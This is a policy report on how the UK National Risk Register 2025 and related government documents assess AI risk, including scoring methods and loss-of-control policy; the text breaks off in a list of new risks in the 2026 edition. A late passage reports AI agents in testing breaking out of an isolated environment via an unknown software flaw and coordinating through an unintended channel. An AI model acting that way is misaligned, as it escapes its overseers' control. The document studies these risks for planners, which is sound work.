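# The UK National Risk Register 2025 and how it treats artificial intelligence

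## What is the National Risk Register, and how does it assess a risk?

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the UK government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country could face, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and the collapse of the electricity grid. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates crisis planning across government, has published editions since 2008. The *National Risk Register* (2025) came out on 16 January 2025, and the *National Risk Register 2026* replaced it on 14 July 2026. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks under nine themes, including terrorism, cyber, accidents and systems failures, and human, animal and plant health. Most entries give a scenario, scores for its likelihood and impact, the resources responders would need, and a description of how recovery might go.

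The government wrote the register for emergency planners, including those in charities; businesses, especially those that run critical infrastructure; and academics who can challenge the assessments. It refers the general public to the Prepare website instead. This is a fairly new approach. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report on how the UK plans for disasters, still described the register as a document for the general public, with advice for households.

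The NRR is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The 2019 NSRA held about 130 risks, and officials produced it at two levels of secrecy. Local resilience forums, which bring together each area's emergency services, councils and health bodies to prepare for emergencies, base their own plans on the less secret version. The NRR is shorter and gives scores but little of the data behind them. For the most sensitive risks, it gives only one score for a whole group.

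### From a hazard to a scenario

Every risk in the NSRA has a risk owner, the department or public body responsible for assessing it. A risk must first qualify for inclusion, and an internal UK government method paper lists the tests used in an earlier round of the NSRA. A risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security. It also generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. Officials could still leave a risk out if a more likely one would have similar consequences, or if there was too little evidence to assess it.

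Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee that a probability threshold only works if somebody can estimate the probability reasonably well. Hilton argued that nobody can do this for highly uncertain risks, so assessors end up excluding them because of a speculative number.

Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk and excludes highly unlikely variations. The scenario is not a forecast, but planners use it to decide what to prepare for. The owner consults scientists, industry, other departments and the intelligence agencies, but the choice of scenario is still a judgement. The House of Lords committee placed it somewhere in the wide range between the worst thing that could possibly happen and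 the most likely outcome.

How an owner uses that discretion affects every later step, because the scores describe only the scenario. Hilton pointed to the old pandemic influenza scenario, which officials had chosen partly by asking what it was reasonable for the NHS to plan for. If scenarios are chosen this way, they already include a decision about how much preparation to expect, so comparing two scenarios is not quite the same as comparing two risks.

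A single scenario can also narrow planning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on one worst case per risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a Cabinet Office-commissioned review of the 2019 NSRA, gives similar advice. The government had already agreed, in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), to add scenarios where the impacts and the necessary response would differ. The 2025 edition, for example, has separate scenarios for coastal, river and surface water flooding.

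### Scoring likelihood and impact

The likelihood score measures the chance that a scenario happens at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and the risk's owner estimates the chance from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is two years. Assessors consider the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, then combine the three into one percentage.

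The NSRA used to assess every risk over two years. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer." In 2022 the government agreed to look up to five years ahead where it could, but it kept the two-year limit for malicious risks because it considered the uncertainty beyond that unacceptable.

Assessors place both kinds of percentage on the same likelihood scale and score impact on a separate scale, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact indicators.

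| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each step up the likelihood scale is roughly a fivefold increase in probability. The top band starts at only 25% because, as the UK government explains, everything in the NSRA is relatively unlikely.

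The different periods are easy to forget because both kinds of risk share one scale. If an attack has a 5% chance of happening within two years and the underlying rate stays constant, its chance over five years is about 12%. The chart therefore understates how likely an attack is compared with a flood given the same percentage. Vallance warned the peers that the different ways of calculating the two likelihoods could skew planning and funding.

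Impact is broader than deaths and money. Owners score seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries and evacuation
- behaviour, such as public outrage
- essential services
- the economy
- the environment
- security
- international relations

Each of the seven impact dimensions gets a score from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and officials combine these scores into one overall figure. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the average then in use was not meaningful and that the government should show the separate effects. An average can hide a very bad result on one dimension if the others are mild. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) now describes the method differently, saying that the most severe consequences drive the impact score.

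The top impact band has no upper limit, so a scenario with 1,500 deaths scores 5 for fatalities, and so does one with 150,000 or 15 million. Hilton extended the scale upwards in the same proportions and found that Covid-19, with more than 100,000 UK deaths, would score 7 or 8, and that the financial crisis of 2008–09 could reasonably score 7. On the 2025 matrix, a pandemic shares the top row with a civil nuclear accident, a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site, larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and a failure of the national electricity transmission system. Planners cannot tell from these scores which would be the worst, or by how much. Capping the score at 5 matters much more when users are deciding how much to spend on preventing each catastrophe than when they only need to know that an event would be catastrophic.

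### Expert challenge and the matrix

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the scores before they become final. They look for gaps and inconsistencies, flag uncertainty and point out long-term trends. Senior scientific and security advisers and ministers then sign off the whole NSRA. Hilton, whose evidence drew on twelve interviews with civil servants, still found that some academics felt officials did not listen to them enough. Hilton also reported a concern that departments might overstate or understate their own risks to change the priority those risks receive.

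Officials plot the results on the risk matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Each score also has a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the assessment. On the pages for individual risks, lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty. For some risks, the uncertainty in likelihood spans a factor of ten or more. The House of Lords committee doubted that showing the uncertainty this way was enough, and it questioned how far anyone should use the matrix to set priorities in such cases.

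The 2025 edition plots cyber attacks on infrastructure as a single dot at impact 3 ("moderate") and likelihood 4. For malicious risks like these, likelihood 4 means a 5–25% chance within two years. The dot's position is an average across a group of scenarios, so it doesn't show how much they differ. In one scenario, attackers cause a significant loss of gas supply, and repairs to the affected infrastructure take about three months. In another, they bring down the whole electricity transmission system. Everyone without a generator loses power at once, water and telecommunications are also disrupted, and full restoration could take up to seven days, or months for some critical services if the damage is severe.

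"Moderate" is a strange rating for the second scenario, since a failure of the same transmission system without an attack has its own entry at impact 5. The cyber version presumably scores well above 3 by itself, and milder scenarios in the group pull the average down, but readers of the NRR cannot check this. The UK government groups its most sensitive risks so that it can publish something about them without revealing information that bears on national security or commercial interests. That is a fair reason, but a grouped score is a poor guide to the most severe scenario in the group.

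### Acute and chronic risks

The NRR covers acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. Chronic risks are continuing challenges that gradually wear down the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. They usually unfold over a longer time than acute risks, and governments deal with them mainly by changing policy rather than sending in emergency services. The government classes AI as a chronic risk.

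The government used to assess chronic risks by the same method as other risks. The internal method paper, whose examples include modern slavery and child sexual abuse, required owners to write the scenario as an increase or decrease in the problem over a specified period. Estimating whether something will happen at least once in two years makes sense for a dam collapse but is odd for a problem that already exists. The 2020 edition was the last to include chronic risks. The government then removed them from the NSRA, and therefore from the NRR, which is the public version of the NSRA.

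The UK government says it leaves chronic risks out of the register because this makes the register easier for emergency planners to use, and because scoring by probability and impact works less well for risks that are systemic and enduring. It now assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and published the results in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

Chronic and acute risks still interact. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and severe, and antibiotic resistance could make a pandemic deadlier. For the 2026 edition, the UK government introduced a requirement that whenever it updates the NSRA or NRR, risk owners must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse.

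### Planning for common consequences

The government cannot list every possible emergency, so it selects risks that represent the full range, assesses their impacts, and prepares for the effects that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land, and the loss of power or water. A hospital, for example, needs backup power whether a storm, a cyber attack or a faulty software update has cut off the mains. Officials use the impacts of all the NSRA risks to derive a set of National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which act as a benchmark for general capabilities.

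So the country may be at least partly prepared for a risk that is missing from the register, since officials may have judged that an existing scenario already covers its consequences. Similarly, in the earlier method paper, risks in the matrix's red zone were likely to need specific plans, while limited and moderate risks could rely on generic planning.

The approach depends on the chosen scenarios being representative enough, and Covid-19 showed how this can fail. The government had assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would cover much of what other respiratory diseases would require. According to Hilton, the influenza strategy contained very little about reducing the spread of infection, beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and did not discuss lockdowns. General capabilities help when an unfamiliar cause has familiar effects, but they help less when the new event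 calls for a response that nobody has planned.

### The dynamic process

Until recently the government reassessed the whole NSRA every two years. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that this was too slow for some risks, especially technological ones. A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said that missing how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely was a significant blind spot. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended basing each risk's timetable on how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society. But Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the committee that a regular deadline forces people to act.

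The government chose a dynamic process in which officials can reassess a risk or add a new one whenever the evidence or circumstances change. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on this process.

The 2025 edition of the National Risk Register lists changes to eleven entries since August 2023, but only three involve a new score. The likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3, and the impact of a major outbreak of African swine fever rose from 2 to 3. Most of the other changes revised a scenario or its variations. The public register was still published as a fixed document. The next edition followed eighteen months later, and in between, officials could revise the classified assessment without changing the public version.

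## What does the 2025 edition say about AI, and how does that differ from 2023?

AI appears in two places in the 2025 edition of the National Risk Register: two sentences on page 18 and a table row on page 19. Both are in the short passage on chronic risks at the end of the chapter on method, and together they come to fewer than sixty words in a 186-page document.

On page 18, the UK government describes AI as a risk "being examined" and says advances in the technology have implications for both chronic and acute risks. For example, AI could lead to more misinformation and disinformation, and it could make the economy less competitive if the country handles it badly. The government does not specify what handling it badly would mean, so the second example could cover adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly.

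Neither example is an emergency. Just before giving them, the government explains how climate change and antibiotic resistance make emergencies worse, but it doesn't do the same for AI. It says that AI has acute implications without identifying any.

The table on page 19 was new in 2025. It has 26 drivers of chronic risk under seven themes:

| Theme | Drivers of chronic risk |
|---|---|
| Security | changing nature of terrorism; changing nature of serious and organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
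| Technology and cybersecurity | changing cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms and services; dominance of global technology companies; use and capability of AI |
| Geopolitical | challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical materials; pollution and environmental degradation |
| Societal | demographic change; disproportionate impact on vulnerable people; disinformation and misinformation |
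| Biosecurity | antimicrobial resistance; animal disease; foodborne disease; plant pests; expansion of engineering biology; collection and use of biological data |
| Economic | reliance on global supply chains; emerging financial systems; skills shortages and mismatches |

The government gives no scores, ranking or explanation for any of the 26. "Use" presumably covers what people do with AI, and "capability" what the systems can do. That is broad enough to include a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. However, the edition does not use the term "loss of control" or "frontier AI", the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models. Some of AI's likely effects also fall under other rows. For example, disinformation, the government's first example of what AI could worsen, has a separate row under another theme.

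A risk on the chronic list can also have an emergency entry. Animal disease, for example, has four emergency scenarios, including foot and mouth disease and African swine fever. Plant pests have two, and terrorism has a whole theme. So the chronic label alone doesn't explain why AI has no emergency scenario.

### The emergency scenarios

AI does not appear in Chapter 4, which describes the emergencies and makes up most of the register. The closest reference is in the entry on cyber attacks against telecommunications, where the government notes that states and other groups are seeking an advantage through "advanced technological capabilities."

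The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks describes the government's efforts to detect dangerous materials and restrict access to them and their precursors. It does not discuss access to expertise, which is where an AI system that answers technical questions would matter most. The finance entries describe a hostile state or criminal group disabling a payment network for at least a week, and a technical fault taking down a major bank. Neither scenario gives AI a role in causing the disruption. The entry on nuclear miscalculation, in which one state misreads another's intentions and launches a strike, does not mention automated systems for warning or decision-making.

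The absence of AI is oddest in the entry on public disorder. The government attributes disorder to long-standing grievances or a spontaneous reaction to a single incident, and does not mention false information from AI or any other source. The entry on attacks on government includes interference in elections but not fabricated audio or video. A new paragraph of advice elsewhere in the edition warns that some online information is misleading and recommends a checklist for deciding whether to trust it, but does not mention AI.

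An existing scenario may still cover the consequences of an emergency caused by AI. For example, the government calls its scenario for a regional loss of all phone and internet connections "cause-agnostic", meaning that it applies whatever the cause. The government also acknowledges in a footnote that it holds a scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK at a higher classification, so the classified assessment may contain other scenarios that the public one leaves out.

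### What changed from the August 2023 edition

The two sentences on page 18 are identical to those in the 2023 edition, published seventeen months earlier. Both editions therefore describe AI as "being examined", although by 2025 officials had examined it enough to include it in a new table on the next page. Probably nobody revised the sentences when the table was added.

The 2023 edition also had a separate text on AI, one of four on individual chronic risks. It began with benefits such as faster progress in pharmaceuticals, which the government hoped to accelerate through its Foundation Models Taskforce, a team working on large general-purpose AI models. The government then acknowledged "a range of potential risks" and said it was uncertain how far AI would transform society. It added that fields where the UK is strong can also make it vulnerable.

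The rest of the 2023 text was about policy. The government said it would host the first global summit on AI safety, where countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the risks. It also cited its 2021 National AI Strategy and repeated a commitment from its 2023 white paper to establish a central risk function to identify and monitor AI risks.

The 2025 edition omits all of this. Some of it was out of date, since the summit took place in November 2023 and the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The omission of the central risk function matters more, because readers cannot tell from the 2025 edition whether the government kept its promise.

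The 2023 text on AI contained little about the risk itself. It had no figures and named no specific harm. The texts on the other three chronic risks had figures: 1.2°C of warming in the UK since the pre-industrial period, 7,600 UK deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance, and a cost of at least £37 billion a year from serious and organised crime. Most of the AI text that the government removed described its own policies.

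The forewords also differ. In *Foreword*, Dowden (2023), then deputy prime minister, mentioned AI straight after the war in Ukraine, Covid-19 and climate change, as an example of technologies that bring both opportunities and risks. Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister who wrote the 2025 foreword, did not mention AI. His example of a technology risk was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disrupted services around the world. But he also left out climate change and Ukraine, and chose recent events such as street disorder and the floods in Valencia, so the omission of AI is only weak evidence of a change in priorities.

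### The list of changes and the two cyber scenarios

The UK government lists eleven changes near the front of the 2025 edition, and none of them concerns AI. Besides the three new scores, four entries have an updated scenario: cyber attacks on health and social care, cyber attacks on transport, disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe, and failure of gas supply infrastructure. Volcanic eruptions, wildfires and avian influenza have new variations, and the entry on malicious drones no longer has a matrix.

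The government's list of changes omits the removal of the 2023 entry on a malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure. The government still gives the total as 89 risks, but Chapter 4 now has 88 entries. Even so, no unlisted change can have added AI to the emergency scenarios, because the term does not appear in any of them.

The health scenario is much more severe in the 2025 edition. In both editions, ransomware (malicious software that locks data so attackers can demand payment) spreads quickly through health and care IT systems. The share of systems infected rises from at least half in 2023 to at least 90% in 2025, and the government's description of the disruption changes from "significant" to "catastrophic." The 2023 scenario drew on WannaCry, a global attack in 2017 that affected about 30% of NHS trusts and lasted four days before someone identified its kill switch.

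The new version assumes that the attack also hits two critical suppliers. The government's new example is the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory supplier that processes blood tests for NHS organisations, mainly in south-east London. The two worst-affected trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In the full scenario, services return in phases over several months to years, and the government considers it highly likely that more people would die as the effects of delayed care build up.

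None of this changed the published score, which is still the average for all cyber attacks on infrastructure.

The transport scenario is more specific in the 2025 edition. The 2023 edition described an attack on an unnamed critical network that went down for several hours and returned to normal over several days. The 2025 edition uses shipping as an illustration. Attackers disrupt five ports in different parts of the country for at least two days during a peak period, and at first nobody can tell that the cause is malicious. Restoring the systems takes from hours to months, and the cost could threaten the long-term viability of smaller ports. The government considers similar attacks on rail or aviation equally plausible.

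The government does not discuss AI in either scenario, so its effect has to be inferred. AI would probably change the likelihood most. AI tools that find software flaws or write convincing phishing emails make attackers more capable, especially groups that could not previously have attempted an attack on this scale. Targets could become more or less vulnerable, because defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but this only helps if hospitals and ports install the fixes in time.

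AI would add less to the impact of the health scenario. If ransomware infects 90% of systems and the rest go offline, the outage could not get much wider, whether or not the attackers used AI to write their software. Staff would have to work from paper records, rearrange appointments and recover what they could from backups either way.

The scenarios look weaker on simultaneous attacks. One covers a single mode of transport, and the other covers the health and care system and its suppliers. If AI lets one group run many attacks at once, hospitals and ports could need the same government cyber specialists in the same week, and neither scenario includes that. Recovery could also take longer if the malware adapts while staff are trying to remove it.

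Both scenarios also assume that someone intends the attack. If an AI system broke into a hospital network without anyone intending it to, patients would face much the same disruption, but officials estimating its likelihood would have no human intent to assess.

### Was AI downgraded or moved?

The 2025 edition has less text on AI than the 2023 edition. It drops the mention in the foreword and the longest passage on the subject. These cuts probably don't mean that the government had downgraded the risk. Neither edition has an AI entry, so there was no score to lower, and in 2023 the government was already discussing AI under chronic risks. The 2025 edition also drops the separate texts on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, and the government is unlikely to have downgraded all four risks.

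More plausibly, AI became part of the government's new process for chronic risks. The government wrote in 2023 that it was establishing this process, and in 2025 that it had done so. The process uses futures and systems thinking to help policymakers work out what each risk could mean for their own area. These methods explore how trends might develop and affect one another. The 2025 table includes all four subjects of the 2023 texts.

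AI had no earlier emergency entry, so "moved" is slightly too strong. It gained a formal place in an assessment, but the government published less explanation of it. In January 2025 the analysis behind the table was an internal, classified document, and the government did not publish a version until July. Until then, the public had only one row of a table in place of the 2023 text.

The new process also doesn't address AI's implications for acute risks. The government says these implications exist, but it designed the process for chronic risks. Emergency planners would need to find the acute implications in the Chapter 4 scenarios, which don't include them in the 2025 edition.

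## Where else does the government assess the risks of AI?

On 20 February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios for a loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He did not commit to including them, but wrote that officials keep every risk in the register under review. He pointed instead to the public Chronic Risks Analysis and to the AI Risk Register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios but which the government does not appear to have published.

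### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The UK government published the Chronic Risks Analysis on 8 July 2025, six months after the register and for much the same readers. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence to ministers. It covers the 26 drivers of chronic risk listed in the 2025 register, although end-to-end encryption has no chapter because officials were still reviewing it.

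For each risk, officials first gathered published evidence and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They used existing government scenarios to look ahead, and ran workshops where there were none. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. Each chapter describes the present situation, some short-term trends and some longer-term uncertainties, but doesn't give a score.

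The UK government's argument against scoring enduring risks by probability holds for much of AI. Biased automated decisions already happen, so the chance of at least one in the next five years is 100%, which doesn't help planners. But the argument doesn't apply to a biological attack planned with the help of AI, which would be a discrete event. Officials already score biological attacks by likelihood and impact in the National Security Risk Assessment. Because the government treats AI only as a chronic risk, it doesn't score AI's effect on such events either.

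The analysis is also an assessment made at one point in time. The government plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

### What the AI chapter covers

The chapter on AI is four pages long and focuses on frontier AI. Its headline figure is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or increases eight- to sixteenfold each year. The government took this figure from a review published in 2023.

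The chapter describes how AI systems can make unfair decisions because of biases in their training data, and how attackers can insert harmful data to skew a system's output. People can also use AI to spread disinformation, commit fraud, carry out cyber attacks and produce child sexual abuse material. Automation could put people out of work and reduce income tax revenue, although the government thinks businesses could also use frontier AI alongside human staff instead of replacing them. The chapter also briefly mentions privacy, copyright, global inequality and energy use.

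The government expects that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. It suggests that disinformation could increase mistrust most among people who have lost their jobs. For the longer term, it is unsure how many jobs AI will displace and warns that a military and economic arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

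Much of this would apply equally to an ordinary system for sorting job applications, as the government partly acknowledges. The ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision sets recent frontier models apart, but the chapter does not discuss it. Its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and creating images from text.

The chapter names some of the acute implications of AI that the 2025 register left unspecified. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks: cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. AI could help people carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". Each connection gets one short caption. The government does not estimate how much more likely AI makes either kind of attack, or say whether the register's scores already allow for it.

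Neither the AI chapter nor the cross-cutting analysis at the end of the document mentions loss of control. The closest passage is in the chapter's definition of the risk, where the government warns that advances in AI could outpace safety measures but doesn't explain what would happen if they did. In the cross-cutting analysis, officials identify the risks with the most and the fewest connections to others, and AI is in neither group. They mention AI mainly as a technology that could be combined with engineering biology to produce new vaccines.

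The omission looked odd three months later, when Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke publicly about the need to prepare for autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. A House of Lords Library briefing from the following winter describes his remarks.

The government cites three national programmes as examples of mitigation: AISI, a laboratory for AI security research, and an NHS body that brings health services together with academics and technology companies. A council or ambulance service could not copy any of them.

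### The AI Risk Register

The government kept its 2023 promise of a central function for monitoring AI risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, and one of the team's main jobs was to develop and maintain the AI Risk Register, according to the ministerial answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2024).

Most public information about the register comes from short ministerial answers like this one. The register lists individual AI risks that could affect the UK's national security, economy and society. Bhatti (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the team assesses and monitors these risks and identifies an owner in government for each. Jarvis added in 2026 that the register covers "the full spectrum" of AI risks. None of these ministers explained how officials score the risks or what happens in the loss-of-control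 scenarios. When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks the register contained, the answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, did not include a number.

In that answer, the Conservative government committed to publishing the register and said it would begin in spring 2024. Labour took office that July. In December, a peer asked what had become of the plan. Patrick Vallance, who had earlier criticised the two-year outlook of the National Security Risk Assessment, was by then a minister. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. The government does not seem to have published the register since.

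There may be good reasons to keep parts of the register secret, since a detailed account of how AI could help someone make a weapon would help people who want to make one. But the government handles the same problem in the National Risk Register by publishing grouped scores and leaving out sensitive details, and it could presumably do something similar for AI.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the register now. Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, which does not mention the register or the team that ran it. In September ministers sent out a fuller breakdown, which gave AI growth and infrastructure to the business department. They admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had not been assigned to a department,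 Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

The only later trace of the team is in guidance for people who build or buy AI systems for government. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with DSIT's central team, although DSIT no longer existed. Officials had used nearly the same wording before the closure, so this may be old text that nobody updated.

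The Cabinet Office is the most likely new owner of the AI Risk Register, because it took over AI strategy. If so, it would be responsible for both that register and the National Risk Register, and officials could more easily turn an entry in one into a scenario in the other.

### What the AI Security Institute contributes

AISI's job is to supply evidence about the risks listed in the Chronic Risks Analysis and the AI Risk Register. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. They test advanced models and advise the government on what they find. In a written answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan listed AISI's priorities as cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously.

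A second answer that day responded to a question about which mechanisms coordinate preparations for loss of control across government. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) described research rather than those mechanisms. AISI studies the capabilities that could help an AI system evade human control, and how likely models are to act against their operators' intentions. It also supports the Alignment Project, a funding consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research into AI systems that reliably follow human goals.

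This work is useful, but it isn't coordination. Narayan didn't mention the Central AI Risk Function, which would have been the natural example because it worked with AISI to coordinate efforts against AI risks, including loss of control. The House of Lords Library had noted this role two months earlier.

AISI's published evidence is strongest on cyber attacks. In May 2026 it published tests of how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop finishing it reliably. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a human expert would need for it. The length models could finish reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September in *Artificial intelligence update*. At the five-month doubling rate, that length would grow about fivefold in a year and about twelvefold over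 the eighteen months between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the National Risk Register.

Officials can use a trend like this when they score a cyber attack, because an attacker's capability is part of what they assess. They cannot convert it directly into a likelihood, because a criminal group with a much better tool may still choose other targets, and a hospital may have fixed the flaw the tool would exploit.

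Narayan gave no comparable figure for biology in the September statement. The statement did mention £115 million for two new programmes. One is on AI biosecurity, and the other is meant to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

AISI reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. By summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended during testing or development. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through an unintended channel.

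Narayan told Parliament that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. Some of the developers had deliberately reduced safeguards for the tests, and some had configured the test environments wrongly. But he also said that the organisations affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards, so an organisation cannot assume that meeting the standard will protect it.

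AISI is less confident about future models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI published on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI considers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The same day, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

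### What a local planner can learn

A member of a local resilience forum who wants to prepare the area's hospitals for a cyber attack that uses AI can use the 2025 register's ransomware scenario for health and care. The Chronic Risks Analysis adds that AI could make attacks more sophisticated, and AISI's figures show that the tools are improving quickly.

The planner can also run an exercise using instructions in the UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios that combine them, and follows one scenario from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. The group then decides what to change now, what to keep doing and what to wind down, and chooses its top three measures. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and firms try to hire more people to defend their systems but can't find enough with the right skills.

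This is a good way to find weaknesses in an organisation, but it differs from planning for a reasonable worst case. The government advises groups to avoid overly utopian or dystopian thinking, and to ask about the upside if a discussion becomes too bleak. It also tells them not to reject ideas as too improbable while brainstorming. A group that follows this advice could still easily settle on a moderate scenario, but an emergency planner needs to know how bad things could plausibly get.

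The planner cannot tell from public documents whether the register's likelihood score for cyber attacks already reflects AISI's findings. If it doesn't, the real likelihood could be higher than the published one by an unknown amount. For biological attacks, the public link to AI is a caption in a diagram. The version of the National Security Risk Assessment that local forums receive may contain more, but Jarvis did not say whether the forums can see the AI Risk Register.

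An incident that starts with an AI system acting on its own is even harder to plan for. The planner would need to know how long it might last and which organisation would lead the response. A hospital that loses its computers can go back to paper records whatever the cause, but if the safest response is to disconnect an AI system that several local services share, somebody has to know beforehand which services depend on it and whether they can run without it. In October 2026, officials were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

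## Should a loss of control over AI have its own emergency scenario?

Few people have discussed this question in public. Much of the published criticism of how the register treats AI dates from August 2023. Since then, the debate has mostly been about how to regulate AI companies.

### Reactions to the 2023 and 2025 editions

Tech Monitor (2023) reported that when the 2023 edition came out, Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. By 2026 Jones was a minister, and he presented to Parliament an edition that still listed AI as a chronic risk.

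Other coverage of the 2023 edition focused on different risks. The Record, a cyber security news site, wrote about the cyber scenarios and noted that the government had combined them into one score. Professional Security, a trade magazine, explained the nine themes and the idea of a reasonable worst-case scenario. The same month, CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security research, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. It recommended measures at every stage of an AI system's life, but as general advice on AI policy.

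The 2025 edition's treatment of AI seems to have attracted almost no comment. There was little to comment on, since the government had repeated two sentences from 2023 and added a row to a table. The closest thing to a response is a question Iqbal Mohamed asked in February 2026, but it was about the next edition, and Jarvis made no commitment in reply.

People have written far more about AI risk in general. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 peers called for emergency powers, such as an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the *UK ASI Security Bill*, wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified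 ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt a model's deployment.

These proposals are mainly about controlling developers and their models. An emergency scenario is for the people who have to respond if those controls fail, so a new law would not remove the need for one.

### The 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government removed the entry on Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less, and added seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). However, this press release and the government's guide to the edition name eight new risks between them:

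- interference in the democratic process
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
- digital resilience failure, a widespread IT outage like the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

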